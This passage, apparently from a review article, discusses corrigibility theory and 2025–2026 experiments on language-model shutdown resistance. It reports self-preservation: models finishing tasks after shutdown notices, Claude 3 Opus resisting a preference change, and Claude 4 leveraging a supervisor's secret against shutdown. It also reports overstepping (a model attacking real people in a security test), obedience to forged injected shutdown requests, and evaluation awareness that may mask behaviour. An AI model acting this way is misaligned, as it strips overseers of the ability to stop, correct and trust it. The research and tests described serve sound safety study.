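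Turner saw corrigibility as a way of thinking, in which an agent is aware that its motives may be flawed in ways it can't fix and defers to people for that reason. Turner thought Holtman had established a formal property that might produce corrigible behaviour in some situations, and had then used the name "corrigibility" for that narrower property. In Turner's view, indifference to a button might be necessary for corrigibility but wasn't sufficient. In his own work, Turner writes "POWER" for the quantity in the theorems and "power" for the everyday notion, and argues separately that the first is a reasonable stand-in for the second.

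Holtman replied that mathematicians often use an ordinary word as shorthand for a formal property. Five of the paper's six properties came straight from the 2015 list, and Holtman had assumed in 2019 that safety researchers would understand "corrigibility" to mean that list. Holtman later realized that they used the word in many different ways, and so tried to avoid it in technical papers. Holtman also suspected the critics of wanting a mathematical guarantee of perfect safety. The paper offered a low but non-zero risk of failure, and Holtman didn't think anyone could do better.

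Turner and Holtman also disagreed about what a button press is. In the games, a press is one of the things the agent can observe. Turner asked how an advanced agent was supposed to distinguish a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it. Holtman's agent makes no such distinction and stops at any press. Holtman would rather accept an occasional accidental shutdown than rely on a machine to judge, in an emergency, whether a person pressed the button.

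This is a sensible choice for a stop button, but Turner's worry was more general. The proofs assume that the agent's model of the world contains the button and that the designer can point to it. Holtman answered that engineers routinely do this for simple signals and can keep it reliable by keeping the agent's surroundings familiar. The owners of a paperclip factory, for instance, could confine an AI to the building and keep out intruders and radically new technology. Turner doubted that anyone could hold an advanced AI's surroundings constant or be sure of surviving the tests.

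Turner had read about six pages of the paper and said the comment was mainly about the abstract. Turner was right about the abstract, since a reader who knew only the ordinary meaning of "corrigibility" would have expected far more than six properties in a non-hostile universe. But an overly broad name doesn't make Holtman's theorems false, and neither Turner nor Yudkowsky identified an error in them.

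### Monster-barring

In Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, a student named Delta redefines "polyhedron" to exclude the hollow cube, a counterexample to the theorem the class is discussing. In this dispute, the counterexample is a solution to a toy model, which threatens the claim that nobody can design a corrigible agent even in that setting. A critic who responded by expanding the meaning of "corrigibility" so that the solution no longer counted would be making the same move as Delta.

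Turner's broader meaning predated the dispute, however. The 2015 paper's informal definition was already broader than its five desiderata, and the paper also expressed hope for an agent that understands it may be flawed. Holtman also had a good defence, because he had taken most of his definition from the same paper before proving anything. Neither was monster-barring, or redefining a term to exclude a counterexample, because the 2015 paper contained two definitions and each had chosen a different one.

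MIRI's renaming of the problem comes closer, because a repaired formula for switching goals no longer looks like a solution once the problem is about learning preferences. But the retrospective doesn't mention the repair, so the new name can hardly be a response to it. The new name also fits the researchers' 2015 statement that the button stood for correction in general.

A commenter on the forum post made the more serious accusation that MIRI changes how it treats evidence from language models to suit its principles. When a model seems to resist correction, the commenter said, MIRI claims that its principles predicted this, but if somebody finds another cause that is easy to fix, MIRI says that the principles apply only to superintelligence. The retrospective does the first of these. It cites a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus resisted a change to its preferences, and says that well-informed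 people had expected this result since the 2000s.

Limiting a claim to superintelligence is exception-barring, and there may be good reasons for it. A weaker model might not see that resisting correction would serve its goals, or it might notice that it was being tested. But if an obedient model is too weak to count against MIRI's claim, a disobedient model of the same ability can't count for much in its favour. Defenders in the discussion accepted part of this, and one described such experiments as some evidence but said that nobody should draw strong conclusions from them alone.

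## Shutdown tests on language models, 2025–2026

By 2025 researchers could put language models in roughly the parcel robot's position, with a shutdown about to interrupt their task. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research describe one such experiment in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026). Thorstad calls it the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far.

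Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. A model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, it learned that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

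This resistance was predictable from the parcel arithmetic, since the models had a task that shutdown would cut short and nobody had told them that the shutdown mattered more. The effect of adding instructions has no counterpart in the early games, where an agent's goal is a fixed function. Telling the models to allow a shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling them to allow it even if it interfered with their task left Grok 4 at 67%. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% when the models were told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

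### A motive to survive or mixed instructions

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suspected that the models didn't know which instruction took priority. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they rebuilt the experiment and ran each version 1,000 times on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting a model as compliant only if it immediately ran the command that would shut it down. A model that first tried to save its answers failed.

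| Instructions | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown in advance | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| Shutdown outranks everything else; comply by running the command | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shut down after handing in the answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive. They didn't claim their wording would work elsewhere. A perfect score over 1,000 runs is still compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%.

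The third version ranked the instructions. It also explained how to comply, because Gemini had sometimes tried to accept a shutdown by not running any more commands. Some of the improvement from 84% to 100% may therefore have come from the explanation rather than the ranking.

Palisade's researchers replied that they had never attributed the resistance to a survival drive, and agreed that the models resisted mainly to finish the task. They disputed that an instruction giving shutdown precedence always removed the behaviour. It hadn't in their own tests, and Google DeepMind confirmed that Palisade's wording worked less well than its own. Palisade's researchers added that someone who searches long enough can find a prompt that produces or removes almost any behaviour, so it matters how hard people looked. They had found shutdown resistance on about their second attempt. They also thought that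 nobody yet knew how to get from an example of a behaviour to explaining when and why models do it.

Readers of the DeepMind post argued about whether the original instructions were ambiguous. One compared the model to someone taking a maths quiz who has been told to let go of the pen if anybody reaches for it, and for whom hiding the pen would be odd. A reply compared it to someone in an escape room who is told that taking the key will end the game early, and who wonders whether getting around this is the real puzzle. Gemini's written reasoning supports the second comparison. The possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge appeared in 33% of the cases where Gemini failed to comply, and in 89% of the rarer cases where it failed to comply after being warned.

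These results do count against the idea that the models value survival for its own sake. A model that did should have resisted at least sometimes when it learned that a newer one would replace it. (One reader pointed to an Anthropic experiment that seemed to show models resisting shutdown without any particular goal. In the case that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 used a fictional supervisor's secret to try to get a planned shutdown cancelled.)

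A confused model would stop if it knew which instruction took priority, whereas a model with an instrumental motive understands that people want it to stop and avoids shutdown because it couldn't otherwise finish its work. Both explanations predict perfect compliance once the model has submitted its answers. The parcel robot would likewise let people switch it off after delivering its last parcel, since v_on − v_off would be zero. Both also predict that clearly ranking the instructions will improve compliance, because the sentence that removes the confusion also gives the model a new goal.

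An experimenter could separate confusion from an instrumental motive by first checking that the model can correctly state which instruction takes priority, and then varying how much work a shutdown would destroy. If confusion is the cause, resistance should stay close to zero however much work would be lost. If the motive is instrumental, resistance should increase with the value of the unfinished work. One reader suggested instilling the competing goal by fine-tuning instead of writing it in the prompt, which would leave no second instruction to misread. Someone who replied predicted that resistance would then be stronger.

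People in that discussion disagreed partly about what to worry about. One critic thought it hardly mattered that a sentence could override the behaviour, because the model had still worked out that avoiding shutdown would help with its task, and training on longer tasks would strengthen this kind of reasoning. A defender of the DeepMind post replied that the problem becomes much easier if people can set a model's goals and their order of priority in plain language. For the defender, the frightening case was a model with long-term goals that nobody had given it, which neither experiment tests for.

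Thorstad, whose objections to the formal theorems run along similar lines, gives four reasons not to infer that future systems will resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe:

1. Nothing in the Palisade task would have caused a catastrophe, or any significant harm.
2. It was a single study of a single task.
3. The problem lay largely with one model out of thirteen, Grok 4, which already had a reputation for being unusually unsafe.
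4. Clearer instructions weakened the effect.

The first is the strongest, because a model may well weigh a lost maths quiz differently from a disaster. The third is true only of the versions that told models to allow a shutdown. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. The fourth helps in a laboratory, but users will often write instructions as incomplete as Palisade's first set. Rajamanoharan and Nanda themselves saw a real risk of accidents when instructions are incomplete.

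### Turning ordinary work into a shutdown test

The second reason has since lost some force. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, describes a method that turns the record of almost any task into a shutdown test. The method cuts off a recorded conversation, inserts a request to shut down, and has a model continue from there.

Biyani and colleagues took 50 records from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (conversations between real developers and coding assistants). They tested seven models with six kinds of request, including a plain order to stop, a production emergency and a warning that the budget was nearly gone. They inserted each request at ten points in each record, for a total of 63,000 tests.

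The source of an order to stop mid-task can be unclear, so Biyani and colleagues gave models a way to check the request's digital signature. A model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check. With the check available, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three. Grok 4.6 never went above 0.4%, much lower than Grok 4's rate in Palisade's task, though the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

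Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check, and others in which they hid a forged shutdown request in a file or query result that the model had to read. In the forged cases, stopping is the mistake. These are the figures for Terminal-Bench:

| Model | Failed to stop, with check | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a forged request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
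| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Gemini obeyed shutdown requests from nearly anyone. Fable 5 ignored almost every forged request, but when it had no way to verify requests, it also ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. Holtman preferred an agent that stops whenever its stop button is pressed, even by accident. That policy is easier to accept for a factory than for a coding assistant that routinely reads strangers' files. For most of these models, adding a signature to genuine requests solves much of the problem.

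On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures to shut down came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. Another model classified the reasons that models gave for continuing, though these may not be their real reasons. In about a quarter of the SWE-chat failures, the model put the task first. In a further 18.5%, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which looks more like a mistake in selecting an option than resistance. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason, at 38.6%, was that the request seemed suspicious, although few of the models that said so used the signature check. Kimi took one budget warning as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

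Both explanations of the Palisade result have some support here. Models sometimes confirm an order and then put the task first, as the games predict, but they do this in well under 1% of all responses on SWE-chat. Misreadings and suspicion are at least as common.

The timing of the failures gives a weaker hint. An agent that gets credit only for finished work loses the most if it is shut down just before it finishes, so failures should become more common near the end. On SWE-bench, the failure rate rose from 0.3% near the start of a record to 1.2% near the end, and DeepSeek's rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. On Terminal-Bench, the rate peaked in the middle and then fell, largely because Qwen treated later requests as less suspicious. The rate barely changed on SWE-chat.

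These experiments concern only the first of the 2015 desiderata, obeying the button. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would get a perfect score. The chatbot in Carey and Everitt's game does this, and most of the other counterexample games also depend on what an agent does before anyone presses the button. Palisade's task comes closer to testing such behavior, since the model gets a warning and has time to interfere. Neither experiment tests whether a model would give up some of its work to keep another program stoppable, as the building-site game does. ShutdownMod also blocked the commands that models proposed, and a model that chose to stop didn't actually shut down.

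### When the model suspects a test

Developers have since released stronger models than the seven in ShutdownMod, and these are harder to test because they so often consider whether they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

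A model that rarely resists shutdown in tests may resist more often in real use. Suppose a model would resist 10% of real shutdown requests but always obeys when it suspects a test. If it suspects one in 96% of test cases, testers will see it resist in 0.04 × 10% = 0.4% of cases, about what the better models scored in ShutdownMod. A model that resists 0.4% of requests whether or not it suspects a test would get the same result. AISI's figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like the first model, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility.

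A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave better. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have resisted shutdown partly because it took the shutdown for a puzzle. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes Anthropic for not settling whether such suspicion improves behavior in Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's reviewers, who used tools for reading the model's internal states, linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But the company said little about whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

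One way to make shutdown tests harder to recognize is to build them from real work. Biyani and colleagues had two other language models judge how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench transcripts scored above 0.9 before the shutdown request. The SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.43 before the request and 0.79 after it, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave transcripts from real use. This is encouraging, but the shutdown request raised the average by 0.36, and the judges were older than the models now best at recognizing evaluations.

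Bad behaviour in a test is informative even if the model thinks nothing is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which an earlier Claude model, during an AISI security test, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In reconstructions, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model suspects a test. This is a problem for shutdown tests, where developers hope to see a low failure rate.

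### Shutdown rules in prose

Developers have begun to write down in ordinary language how they want models to behave. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, described the code as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Its demands include that models accept shutdown, put human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and fail at a task rather than work around the rules ("Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control", THE Journal, September 2026).

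The demand to accept shutdown is the first desideratum of 2015. The second forbids preventing a press of the button, and the rule against workarounds covers much of it, at least where a model would prevent the press to finish its work. The ranking, which puts human control first, changes the fifth desideratum, "otherwise, maximise U_N". It therefore also changes the conflict that Soares and colleagues found between normal work and obedient successors. In the building site example, a model that really put human control first would include the halting feature, provided it understood the rule to cover bulldozers as well as itself. The ranking still doesn't specify how much time the model should spend on the feature. The third desideratum, against causing a press, has no obvious equivalent among these demands, though a model that puts human control first would presumably not trick people into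 pressing the button.

People can look for small situations in which a model interprets a rule like this differently than intended, as Kimi did with the budget warning, but they can't prove a theorem about the rule or refute it with a four-action game and a table of payoffs. Palisade's results with Grok 4 suggest that the wording will matter a good deal, although those instructions were in a prompt and Microsoft intends its code to shape how it builds its models. A rule that models must accept shutdown must also specify whose requests count. That question didn't arise in the 2015 game, because only the programmers could reach the button.
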